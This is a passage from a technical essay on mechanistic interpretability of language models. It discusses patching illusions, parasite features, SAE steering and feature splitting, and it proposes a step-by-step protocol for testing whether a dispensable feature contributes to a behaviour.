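4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The patch took the difference from the first unit and wrote half of it into the second. The network now gives the output for x = 5, although its third unit is still 1.

Removing v is just as misleading. Subtracting the projection onto v from [1, 0, 1] leaves [0.5, −0.5, 1], and the output falls to 0. The table compares v with the units, starting from the run with x = 1.

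| What we change | Output after patching from x = 5 | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 5 | 0 |
| Direction v | 5 | 0 |
| First and second units together | 1 | 1 |

The results for v are identical to those for the third unit. We can tell them apart only by changing the first and second units together, which has no effect.

Language models can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so most directions among the hidden units are disconnected from the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and Tom, although the original circuit study found that this layer contributed almost nothing. They also found a direction in the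 residual stream that encodes the same information, and further experiments on the circuit supported that direction's role.

The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. Researchers can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome with a simple change to one layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a single direction is roughly equivalent to such a change, so the edit can also work through a dormant pathway. That would explain an earlier finding that these edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

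### Is the pathway an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, partly because the test can also classify a genuine feature as an illusion. The test splits a direction into a part that affects the next step and a part that does not, then repeats the patch with only the first part. If the effect mostly disappears, the direction counts as an illusion.

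For the toy network's third unit, the split is

[0, 0, 1] = [0, 0.4, 0.2] + [0, −0.4, 0.8]

The second part has no effect on the output, because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with the first part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the one unit that carries x counts as an illusion under this test. The misleading direction v gives a higher output, 2.6. Wu and colleagues note that the original code also rescales each part to length 1, and they expect this to widen the gap. In the toy network, rescaling removes the gap because the output is then 5 for both directions, so neither version of the test identifies the unit that carries x.

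Wu and colleagues also argue that the toy network can be described in another way. Let s be the sum of the first two units and t the first minus the second. Then

output = s − t + third unit = x − x + x

On this description, s is a real copy of x, and t always cancels the effect of s. Patching along v changes s but not t. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of variables that cancel exactly.

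We can't tell from the algebra which description is better, but we don't need to choose between them to explain an ordinary output. On both descriptions, the first two units together add nothing to the output for any x. An explanation can therefore leave out both s and t without losing anything, but if it mentions s, it must also mention t.

The evidence from GPT-2 is also disputed. Wu and colleagues prefer to measure how often the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. For the directions in MLP layers, this happened in at most 4.2% of cases, although the unpatched model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They conclude that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the logit difference fell, and it can fall substantially even if the answer stays the same. The toy network proves that a patch can work through a dormant pathway, but in GPT-2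 the patch rarely changed the answer.

### Parasite features

Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to this problem. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a related problem there that does not require a disconnected direction. A *parasite feature* links a *discriminative direction*, which separates prompts by some property, to a *steering direction*, which can change the output. The model may use both directions, but it does not use the first to set the second.

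They introduce the idea with a model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". Suppose we add a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but connect its output to nothing. The model behaves exactly as before. But a patch can read this neuron and write to the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. With the patch, gender seems to control the verb, and the model follows "the woman next to the counter" with "are".

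The general form of such a patch is

h′ = h(base) + [r·(h(source) − h(base))]·w

The patch reads the difference between two prompts along r and writes it along w. The patches in the previous sections use the same direction for reading and writing, but a more flexible linear method can use two.

Suppose prompts about men have values near −2 along the discriminative direction, and prompts about women have values near 2. All of them have a value of −3 along the steering direction. The verb is singular when the steering value is below −1 and plural when it is above 1. For each unit of difference between two prompts along the discriminative direction, the patch adds 1.5 units along the steering direction. Patching from a prompt about a woman to one about a man therefore adds about 4 × 1.5 = 6, which moves the steering value from −3 to 3 and makes the verb plural. Patching between two prompts about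 men adds almost nothing, so the verb stays singular. Both results fit the false hypothesis that gender determines the form of the verb.

Sutter and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the two groups are far enough apart and each varies little enough. If the model's ordinary answers also fit the hypothesis, the feature passes the test of causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the network to match interventions on a simpler causal model.

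They then trained such patches on real models. In Pythia 1B, a patch let the subject's gender control the verb, but gender is an implausible explanation of the model's verb choice. An example from addition in Llama 3.1 8B is more worrying because the explanation is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, and a published benchmark had suggested that models may have a variable for this carry. If Llama has one, replacing its value with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The trained patch had this effect, but three further results suggest that it worked through a parasite.

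The patch depends on two dimensions of the activations, so Sutter and colleagues moved the prompts' activations to different points in that plane and recorded the answers. Prompts with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. In Pythia, where the subject's number is a genuine feature, singular and plural subjects were each already in the region that produced their own verb form.

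They also trained patches in which the carry changed the answer by a number other than 10, and these worked for every number from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a 1 doesn't change a sum by 7, so finding a patch that changes it by 10 is little evidence that the model uses the carry in this way. The model may still represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps in a form that linear methods can't detect.

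Finally, removing the whole plane lowered addition accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. This is the weakest of the three results, because a feature can contribute to the right answer without being necessary for it. Sutter and colleagues point out that other components may compensate. The map of the plane is stronger evidence, because a direction that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt can't be how information about the carry normally reaches the answer.

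Sutter and colleagues agree with Wu and colleagues that involving a disconnected direction does not by itself discredit a patch. They object to joining two causally unrelated directions, but they define "unrelated" only informally. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, whereas a carry does affect the tens digit, so whether the objection applies to addition depends on how this model computes the sum.

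They suspect that SAEs could also produce parasites. An SAE latent reads activations through its encoder and writes through its decoder, and the two directions can differ. Training the SAE to reconstruct real activations should limit arbitrary pairings of directions, but one latent could still combine directions that often occur together.

### Steering and the size of the push

Steering can succeed with even less connection to what the model normally does, because researchers choose the direction and its strength. Joshi and colleagues consider a vector that reliably makes a model refuse requests or answer politely. The experiment shows that the output varies with how much of the vector researchers add, which makes the vector a "control handle". Calling it the model's refusal variable would further imply that the model itself sets this direction and uses it to determine whether to refuse.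 The vector might instead mix several concepts, or be one of many vectors with the same effect. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector still works on new kinds of text, and that its effects combine as expected with the model's other computations.

Steering strength can also change which features seem to matter. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three latents in Qwen3-1.7B with labels about philosophy of mind, wonder, and statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre, and counted the answers that contained philosophical vocabulary.

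| Latents steered | Coefficient | Length of the added vector | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 500 | 500 | 0 of 45 (0%) |
| All three | 500 | about 955 | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |
| Philosophy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 of 45 (55.6%) |

At the same coefficient, the latents seem to have an effect only in combination, but adding three directions that are nearly at right angles also produces a much longer vector. Steering the philosophy latent alone with a vector of about that length affects more than half of the answers. Steering all three still affects more, but this comparison includes only the philosophy latent alone, and one of the others might be more effective.

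The answers had also largely broken down. Their vocabulary was only 35% to 39% as varied as normal, although the usual check for loops and very short outputs flagged at most 2.2% of them. But in Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening one latent put the latent's typical vocabulary into 50% to 80% of answers to such questions without making the text less varied. Steering can therefore add content to coherent text, but that doesn't show that the latent helps produce an ordinary recipe, in which this vocabulary rarely appears.

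A latent's label may not predict what steering does either. Without steering, Qwen denied having thoughts or feelings, or described itself as an AI, in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the latent for such disclaimers at a coefficient of 500 lowered the rate to 34.4%, and the model often wrote about contemplation instead, though most of this text was repetitive. Strengthening the latent by 1,000 lowered the rate to 0%, but weakening it by 1,000 also lowered it, to 3.1%. The result was cleaner for a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B, where weakening by 200 raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100% and left most of the text normal. An effect at one strength is therefore poor evidence of what a feature does at its natural level, as the unknown-entity latent also showed.

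### Is steering in both directions a better test?

*Many Are My Names*, the persona study, argues that steering is better than ablation for finding a feature's role, because strengthening one feature produces its effect even when other features carry the same information. Steering in both directions also shows which behaviours a feature promotes and which it suppresses.

For each feature in Gemma 3 4B, the study steered the model by adding or subtracting twice the feature's peak activation. It generated 72 outputs per feature, 12 for each of six combinations of prompt type and steering direction. Another language model then described the effects. The study kept a feature if its effect appeared in at least 10 of the 12 outputs for at least two combinations.

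Adding a feature tests what it can do, whether or not it did so in the original run. This test can therefore reveal a contributor that ablation misses, as when two features are active and either is enough for the answer "Mary". For the same reason, it can't distinguish a contributor from an inactive backup. In the earlier backup example, adding B to a run with neither feature also produces "Mary", even though A alone produced the answer in the original run.

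Subtracting a feature can do more than remove its contribution. An SAE latent never has a negative value, so subtracting twice its peak removes more than it ever contributes, and has an effect even where the latent is inactive. The study found eleven features associated with storytelling that brought out the model's usual Assistant voice when subtracted. For nine of them, less than 1% of their activity came from ordinary Assistant conversations, so they had almost no contribution there to remove. The study suggests that the Assistant is the model's default voice, which these features displace when it tells stories. If so, they help to explain the ordinary Assistant voice only by being inactive.

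The mismatch also occurs with positive steering. Strengthening one early-layer feature made the model interrupt a story with the Assistant's comments on how to write it. But in the study's data, the feature was active only when users asked for stories, so it can't be producing the Assistant's voice in ordinary conversation.

Random directions also often produce consistent effects. When the researchers tested 50 of them at each of three layers, with strengths matched to the real features, 72%, 60% and 40% met the same standard. The researchers reply that their conclusions depend on what the effects were, and that none of the random directions brought out the Assistant. But this effect was rare among the real features too. If it were equally common among the random directions that passed, we would expect about 2.7 cases at the first layer, 0.7 at the second and 0.2 at the third. Finding none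 is modest evidence of a difference at the first layer and little evidence of one at the other two.

The study acknowledges that its steering takes the activations outside their usual distribution, so it also steered the storytelling features at a quarter and half of a typical peak and measured how far the activations moved between the Assistant and other personas. The features still had more effect than random latents. This helps answer the objection that the steering was too strong, but it doesn't show that a feature contributed to a conversation in which it was inactive.

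### Contributors and means of control

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes evidence that a feature is useful for control from evidence that it has a role in the model's computation. A feature can still be useful for control after an explanation based on it has failed. A feature that the model does use may also be dispensable, and so give researchers little control.

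Unlike a mere means of control, a dispensable contributor carries part of the effect in the run we want to explain. It has to be active in that run, and its activity has to affect the output through a route the model is already using. An inactive backup fails the first condition. The second is harder to check, because the output in the toy network responds to the misleading direction v even at v's ordinary values. We also have to check whether something else cancels that response on every input, as t does for s.

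One feature in the persona study is a plausible contributor by this standard. It is strongly active when Gemma plays a character or tells a story, but in only 4.3% of ordinary Assistant conversations. That share rises to 23% when the user expresses stress. In some of the ordinary conversations where the feature is active, the Assistant becomes theatrical and adds stage directions, and subtracting the feature restores the Assistant's usual style. The feature is at least active when the behaviour occurs, but subtracting it may do more than remove its contribution. The study does not claim that the feature is necessary or sufficient.

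Accuracy after removing a feature often doesn't show whether the feature normally contributes to the behaviour. Removing the plane for the carry lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and removing fifteen name latents lowered GPT-2 small's by 1.6. Both models still answered nearly every question correctly. But each name latent tracks a particular name and adds to the model's preference for it, whereas the steering direction in Llama doesn't distinguish sums that need a carry from sums that don't until a patch writes that information into it.

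## Is the single feature the right unit of explanation?

Each name latent in GPT-2 small adds to the model's preference for one name, which is a reason to include it in an explanation. But one could still object that the latent is the wrong thing to cite. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the unknown-entity latent had far less effect than removing a direction fitted to the same contrast, and removing nine latents together nearly abolished performance on the label task. If a behaviour survives the loss of a feature but not the loss of a direction or a group, perhaps the direction or group explains it. The single feature would then capture part of what explains the behaviour, but its boundaries would come from the method used to find it rather than from the model.

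This objection depends on the claims that the boundaries between features come from the method, not the model, and that whatever is necessary for the behaviour is what explains it. There is good evidence that the method determines many of the boundaries, but the claim about necessity is harder to defend.

### How one property ends up in several latents

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and dividing a property among several latents can help achieve this. In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a small one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text.

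*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes splitting from *absorption*, in which a latent for a general property does not activate on some inputs that have the property. Suppose a model represents every city with a direction w₁ and adds a perpendicular direction w₂ for Paris. The activations are then w₁ for other cities and w₁ + w₂ for Paris. An SAE with one latent for w₁ and one for w₂ uses both for Paris. An SAE with one latent for w₁ and one for w₁ + w₂ reconstructs the activations equally well but uses only the second latent for Paris. If both model directions and all latent directions have length 1, the total latent activity for Paris is 2 in the first SAE and about 1.4 in the second, so the sparsity penalty favours the second. Its "city" latent does not activate on Paris, so removing that latent from a sentence about Paris has no effect, even if the model relies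 on the fact that Paris is a city.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, an October study of more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a related pattern they call *feature sharding*. Several latents write nearly the same direction into the activations, but each is active only in certain contexts. They imagine an SAE that has no latent for colour in general, only latents for colour combined with some unrelated feature of the text, such as its grammar. An explanation would then name whichever latent was active and miss that colour was what mattered.

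Zhang and Wang compared two latents in an SAE for Pythia 160M. One responds to "the", and the other to possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles). The first was active at 316 positions and the second at 57, with only 7 in common. Zhang and Wang then added each direction, at equal strength, to 18 prompts at positions where neither latent was active. This raised the logit of the word "aim" by an average of 0.56 for the first and 0.61 for the second. So two latents that respond to different words can have similar effects, although the test covers only one target word and doesn't directly measure what the latents do where they are normally active.

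Sharding can make a latent look unnecessary when we average over many inputs, because the latent is inactive on most inputs where the property matters. But sharding doesn't explain why a behaviour survives removing the latent on an input where it is active. If only one of the latents is active there, the others are not supplying the same direction, so something else must be sustaining the behaviour.

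Vision models may have a similar problem. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that pieces of a concept can give a better reconstruction than the whole, so a latent that nominally detects grass, for example, can be inactive on parts of the grass.

### Different SAEs, different features

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's own units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They tested for completeness and indivisibility using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

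"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting latents from a larger one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which meant they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already represented their information, which was now counted twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

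Some latents in the larger SAEs seemed to combine several latents from a smaller one, so the larger SAEs were not simply more complete. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but the network stores colour and shape separately, so "blue square" is not one of the network's own units.

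"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the decoder directions of the 49,152 latents in a large GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE approximates each direction as a sum of about four parts from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and even when a direction resembles a sum of parts, the model may not have built it from them. The results show that larger SAEs do not reliably find indivisible units, but they do not identify which units GPT-2 uses.

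It is unclear when two SAEs have found the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare three measures of similarity in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*: whether two latents have the same direction, whether they are active on the same inputs, and whether removing them changes the output in the same way. They prove that the first two can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. If one latent splits into four that share its direction and divide its activity equally, each of the four has a directional similarity of 1 with the original but an activation similarity of only 0.5.

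When the output depends linearly on the activations, the third measure follows from

similarity of effects = similarity of activation × cosine between the directions' effects on the output

By this measure, two latents that are never active together score 0, even if they have exactly the same effect when active. The latents for "the" and for possessives therefore probably count as different features, although adding either direction has much the same effect.

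Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the model may have a unique set of units after all. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, and prove that no other set can describe the activations exactly with fewer active directions per input. A set with fewer directions in total could describe them exactly only by using at least twice as many active directions on some inputs. The theorem also assumes that features vary freely in strength, so it doesn't rule out the blue square example, where nine latents need only one active at a time. That example works only if colours and shapes are simply present or absent. If blueness and squareness can vary in strength independently, a single "blue square" direction can't reproduce every mixture.

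According to their theory, small SAEs find the most common features, and larger ones keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, an older method. Some broad features that split at medium sizes returned at larger ones. That pattern disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more latents at once, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents causes much of the splitting.

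Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which means they could be up to about 45 degrees apart. That is far closer than chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but matched directions can still differ considerably. The tests also compare directions and activity patterns, so they can't show whether the model uses the stable features to produce its outputs. Still, the results count against treating every latent as an accident of the method.

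### How many explanations fit one network?

Different methods can also produce different explanations of a whole behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to include the logic gates the network uses and their locations in it.

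They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they tested each possible subnetwork by deleting everything else, and kept those that still computed XOR without error. They then listed the ways to read each unit in these subnetworks as a logic gate that fits its activations. In the algorithm-first search, they started with an algorithm for XOR and looked for groups of units that could represent its intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if swapping values between runs always changed the network's output as the algorithm predicted.

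The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first search covered only two algorithms, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

More explanations passed as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one passing explanation in the algorithm-first search, and none did in the circuit-first search. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few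 layers alone still contained 3,209 working circuits.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement. A perfect circuit plus a harmless extra connection can count as a separate circuit. Some readings may also be compatible. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs can have the value 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", it computes OR, but if we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. Both descriptions are correct but incomplete, and we could avoid choosing between them by reporting the sum.

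The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because each had to predict the results of interventions. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would resolve the problem, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra unit. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component, as the full theory of causal abstraction does.

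### A necessary variable with dispensable carriers

In causal abstraction, we can edit a network, run it and translate the result into the terms of a small causal model, or translate the edit first and run the small model. The two routes must *commute*, meaning that they give the same result.

This gives the objection a precise form. Take the earlier example in which a prompt turns on features A and B, and either is enough for the answer "Mary":

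L = 4·max(A, B) − 2

The small model is L = 4V − 2, where V is 1 if "Mary" has support and 0 otherwise. We translate the features into V by setting V to 1 if at least one of them is on.

| Edit to the network | A | B | V after translation | L in the network | L in the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Turn A off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Turn B off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
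| Turn both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The two routes agree in every row, so V is a correct description of the network. V is also necessary for the answer, because setting it to 0 lowers L to −2. But neither of the features that carry V is necessary. Turning A off leaves V at 1, so ablating A does not remove the variable.

In this example, the objection is right that the pair is the necessary unit, because only the pair can be identified with V. If we identified V with A alone, the small model would predict that L falls to −2 when A is off, but L stays at 2.

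However, V doesn't identify which feature produced the answer. In the earlier backup example, V is 1 both in the ordinary run, where A produces the answer, and after A is removed, where B produces it. V explains why the answer stays the same, but we have to mention A to explain how the model reached it in the ordinary run.

The right variable also depends on what we want to predict. In the majority case, where L = 2(A + B + C) − 3, we can predict the answer from a variable that records only whether at least two features are on. When all three are on, removing A doesn't change that variable. To predict the margin, we need a variable that counts the features that are on, and removing A changes the count from 3 to 2. Both explanations are correct, but the ablation changes the high-level variable in only one of them.

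### What does implementing a computation require?

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to say when a physical system, such as a network or a brain, carries out a particular computation. Their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", allows two steps between the system and the computation. First, we may redescribe the system's variables one-to-one, for example by rotating the activations so that directions replace neurons. Then we may group the new variables into separate sets, one for each variable of the computation, and ignore differences that don't matter to the computation. The system implements the computation only if the result satisfies the commuting condition.

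Finding a computation in a network often requires redescribing the network's activations. In one reported experiment, a network was trained to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. No grouping of the network's neurons corresponded to those steps, but rotating the activations into new coordinates revealed a grouping that did. A computation can therefore be present in a network even when no single neuron carries any of its steps.

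But if any redescription is allowed, the principle excludes almost nothing. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others. Roughly, the theorem is that a large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task under some redescription. The redescriptions can be so convoluted that the researchers had trouble finding them, even knowing they existed. This weakens the objection to single features, because if we can redefine the units freely, we can nearly always find some high-level variable that is necessary for the behaviour, and finding one is little evidence that the model works that way.

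Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that satisfying the condition is enough if we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour, because it tells us how to control the system. But we usually also want to predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging "same" or "different", we expect the child to do the same with pairs of arrows. The explanation supports that prediction only if arrows lead to the same internal judgement, which is unlikely if the variables are unrelated to how the system works. Geiger and colleagues see this as a possible reason to prefer simple redescriptions, such as rotations.

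The choice between a feature and a group therefore has testable consequences. If the "city" latent does not activate on Paris, an explanation that relies on it will make wrong predictions about Paris that an explanation based on the shared direction w₁ will avoid.

### One true decomposition or several?

Researchers often treat splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the right units. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is one right set of units, which they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real mechanism. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. On this view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and change the system for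 a particular purpose. They connect this view with *explanatory pluralism*, the idea that science often needs several models of the same thing.

Pluralism fits V and its carriers well. "V was on" and "A and B were both on" are explanations at different levels, and both can be true. The same may hold for a base64 latent in one SAE and the three narrower latents in another. The broad latent may be enough to explain why a model continues a block of base64, but explaining which character comes next may require the narrower ones.

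Pluralism helps less with the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying, so we can't reconcile them by assigning each to a different question. The network may implement both algorithms in different groups of units, or the standards for accepting an explanation may be too weak to exclude a wrong one. Méloux and colleagues point out that physics also has rival formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe different quantities but make the same predictions.

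Pluralism does not make every decomposition acceptable. A patch that works through a dormant pathway can be useful for controlling a model without explaining its behaviour, so usefulness for control is not enough. Even if Peng and colleagues are right that networks have a unique set of basic features, higher-level explanations would still be possible, just as we usually explain digestion without describing each atom.

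### Do groups have backups too?

Even if the group is the better unit whenever its members are individually dispensable, the group itself is sometimes dispensable too. Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small barely lowered the logit difference, because other heads compensated. By the objection's reasoning, the three name movers together would not explain the answer either, and we would have to add the compensating heads to the group.

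We can keep enlarging the group in this way until the behaviour stops. In the worst case, we end up with the whole residual stream at some layer, which is necessary for every answer the model gives and so doesn't explain this one in particular. Groups don't always have backups, and the search for a replacement for the animacy circuit found nothing compact. But that is true only of particular circuits, so it isn't a general reason to prefer groups.

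The necessary group may not be unique either. In the majority case, removing any two of the three features changes the answer, but removing only one does not, so each of the three pairs is a necessary group. If an explanation had to cite the necessary group, we would have no reason to choose one pair over another. A better explanation is that all three features were on and each added 2 to the margin, which is a statement about single features.

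We also need evidence about single features to decide what belongs in a group. Removing twenty latents may destroy a behaviour even though only five of them matter, and removing another irrelevant latent along with them would give the same result. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that the set of latents active on a text is a meaningful unit in its own right. But a set that is useful for comparing texts may contain many latents unrelated to the behaviour we want to explain.

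The objection succeeds when the division between latents makes no difference to the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* suggests testing whether split latents have distinct causal roles. If later layers responded the same way to the latents for "the" and for possessives, an explanation could cite their shared direction without losing anything, and naming one latent would suggest a distinction the model does not use. Each name latent, however, mainly affects sentences whose answer is its own name. Grouping all the name latents would hide their separate effects, even if the group were the smallest unit the model needed.

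## How should such a claim be tested and worded?

To show that a dispensable feature helps explain a behaviour, a researcher needs evidence that it was contributing in the unaltered run, and that something else keeps the behaviour going without it. A single ablation can't provide both, but a series of tests can:

1. Fix the behaviour, the measure and the inputs in advance.
2. Remove the feature, using a replacement value that occurs naturally.
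3. Remove it again while holding later components at their original values.
4. Remove it together with its suspected substitutes.
5. Insert it alone where the behaviour does not occur.
6. Check the intermediate quantities that the proposed role predicts.
7. Compare the effects with those of matched random features.
8. Repeat the tests on new inputs.

### An invented example

Suppose a model translates English emails into German, which has a formal word for "you" ("Sie") and an informal one ("du"). The model uses "Sie" in emails that begin with greetings such as "Dear Professor Klein". A researcher suspects this is partly due to T, an SAE latent active on titles such as "Professor". The numbers in this example are invented.

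The behaviour is preferring "Sie" to "du", measured by L, the logit of "Sie" minus the logit of "du". The inputs are 200 formal emails, each with a title in the greeting and a formal sign-off, and 200 informal versions with a first name and a sign-off such as "Cheers".

The researcher also decides in advance how to interpret each result. For the name latents in GPT-2 small, Munigety specified three possible outcomes: necessity, contribution and "pure correlation", which meant that ablation had no effect. The last category is too broad, because ablating only one of two interchangeable features would also have no effect.

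| Edit | Average L | Emails where the model prefers "Sie" |
|---|---|---|
| Formal emails, no edit | 4.0 | 200 of 200 |
| Remove T | 2.6 | 194 of 200 |
| Remove T, hold later components | 1.6 | 176 of 200 |
| Remove C | 1.4 | 170 of 200 |
| Remove T and C | −1.0 | 34 of 200 |
| Informal emails, no edit | −3.0 | 0 of 200 |
| Insert T into informal emails | −0.6 | 62 of 200 |

The researcher starts with a *null edit*, one of the controls that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend, which sets T to the value it already has. If the output changes, the editing method itself is affecting the model, perhaps because it discards the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The researcher then removes T by giving it the value it has on the informal version of the same email. L falls from 4.0 to 2.6, but the model still prefers "Sie" in 194 emails.

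Next, the researcher removes T while holding later components at their original values, except for those on T's proposed route to the output. Holding these too would block the effect the experiment is meant to measure. In this example, that route runs through M, a later latent that tracks whether the translation should be formal. L now falls to 1.6, so T was adding 2.4 in the unaltered run. Other components compensated for 1.0 of that when they were not held fixed.

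Most of the response comes from C, a latent for formal sign-offs, whose activity rises from 8 to 11 when T is removed. Removing C alone leaves L at 1.4, but removing both lowers it to −1.0, and the model then usually prefers "du". If no substitute were apparent, the researcher could search for one by ablating other components with T already removed.

Setting T in the informal emails to its value from the formal ones raises L by 2.4. This matches T's contribution to L in the formal emails, but the model still prefers "du" in most cases.

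If T works through M, putting M back to its original value should reverse most of the drop in L. Doing so raises L from 1.6 to 3.8. When the researcher removes T, the model's preference for the formal "Ihr" over the informal "dein" (both meaning "your") also falls by 2.2. This preference would not change if T only raised the score of the word "Sie". The model still translates "Professor" correctly, as expected. M is also higher on unedited emails with a title than on otherwise identical emails without one, which is evidence that the model normally uses this route.

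For comparison, the researcher edits 100 random latents that are active on the same words, changing the activations by the same amount each time. When later components are held fixed, none of these edits changes L by more than 0.3. Removing T together with a random latent as strong as C leaves L at 2.5, so the failure after removing T and C isn't simply the result of editing two latents.

Finally, the researcher repeats the tests on new material. T contributes 2.2 on reworded emails but only 0.3 on text messages, so the claim should cover only emails. The researcher should measure T's effect as well as its activity, because the name latents in GPT-2 small stayed active on reworded sentences but had much less effect. When Munigety tried eight names outside the original set, the most active latent for each name was one of three others, not one of the original ten. A group that is necessary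 on one set of inputs may therefore be the wrong group to test on another.

### What the results allow a researcher to say

| Wording | Results that support it | Does it apply to T? |
|---|---|---|
| "Contributes" | The feature is active in the unaltered run, and removing it has more effect than removing matched random features, at least with later components held. The predicted intermediate quantities also change. | Yes |
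| "Suffices in this context" | Inserting the feature alone, at an ordinary value, produces the behaviour. | No |
| "One of several" | At least one other feature also contributes, and the behaviour continues without either one. | Yes, with C |
| "Backup" | The feature adds almost nothing in the unaltered run but supports the behaviour when another feature is missing. | No |
| "Necessary as a group" | The behaviour stops without the whole group but continues if any one member remains. | Yes, with C |
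| "No role shown" | The feature has no more effect than random features, even with later components held and suspected substitutes removed, or has an effect only at unnatural values. | No |

C isn't a backup either, because it was already adding 2.6 before its activity rose. "No role shown" is a weaker claim than "no role", because the researcher may have missed a substitute.

The researcher could report the finding as follows. On emails of this kind, T contributes about 2.4 logits to the model's preference for "Sie", mostly through M. T is one of at least two contributors, and the model usually still prefers "Sie" when only T is removed, but not when both T and C are removed.

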